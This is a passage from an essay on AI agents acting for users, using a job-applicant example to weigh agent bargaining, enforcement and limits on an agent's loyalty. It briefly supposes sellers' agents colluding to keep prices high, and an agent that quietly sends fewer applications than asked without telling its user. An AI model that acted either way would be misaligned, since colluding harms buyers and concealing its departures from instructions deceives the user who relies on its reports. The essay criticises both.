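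It's unclear how well the model fits AI-written letters. Freelancer.com's tool helped weaker writers most, which made applicants more alike in their ability to produce a good letter. But workers used it unevenly. About 47% of those who tried it used it for fewer than a tenth of their bids, and 26% used it for more than nine-tenths.

Agents might also bargain, since they remove much of the time and effort that makes Coase's solution impractical for people. An employer's agent could ask Maria's agent about salary and start date before accepting an application, which would save both sides time. But this deal leaves out the other applicants, as Pigou's contract between A and B does the people it affects. All 100 applicants' agents could instead agree to send 10 applications each. Each user would gain by breaking the agreement, so someone would have to enforce it. Shahidi and colleagues expect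 agents to make enforcement and identity checks cheaper. The same tools could also help sellers' agents agree to keep prices high.

### Loyalty to the user

Many people would prefer an agent that doesn't count anyone else's interests. Maria may tell her agent the lowest salary she would accept, and she needs to know that it won't go easy on the employer. The employer has its own recruiters and software, and the law already forbids fraud. An agent also knows very little about the strangers it affects, much less than a platform knows about its users. If a developer sets welfare weights for millions of agents, it gains great power that nobody voted to give it. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a supposed altruist becomes a dictator when acting on a mistaken view of what society wants.

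Loyal agents may also help people who are at a disadvantage. A good programmer who writes poorly in English gains from an agent that writes the application letter, and would lose some of that benefit if the agent held back to protect other applicants.

These are good reasons not to let an agent secretly trade its user's interests against other people's, but weaker reasons to make its loyalty unlimited. A lawyer works for one client but may not lie to the court, and clients still trust lawyers. The employer can look after itself, but the other applicants have no say in what Maria's agent sends, and some have no agent of their own. Korinek and Balwit argue that the norms that apply to people should also apply to the AI systems they operate, and that society increasingly needs to impose some norms directly on the systems, because operators may ignore the norms or fail to control their systems.

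Such norms can be few and public. An agent could tell the truth, respect the limits that job sites set, and otherwise do its best for its user. If Maria asked for 20 applications, she would be right to stop trusting an agent that quietly sent 10, but not one that told her the site allows only 10 and asked which jobs she wanted most.
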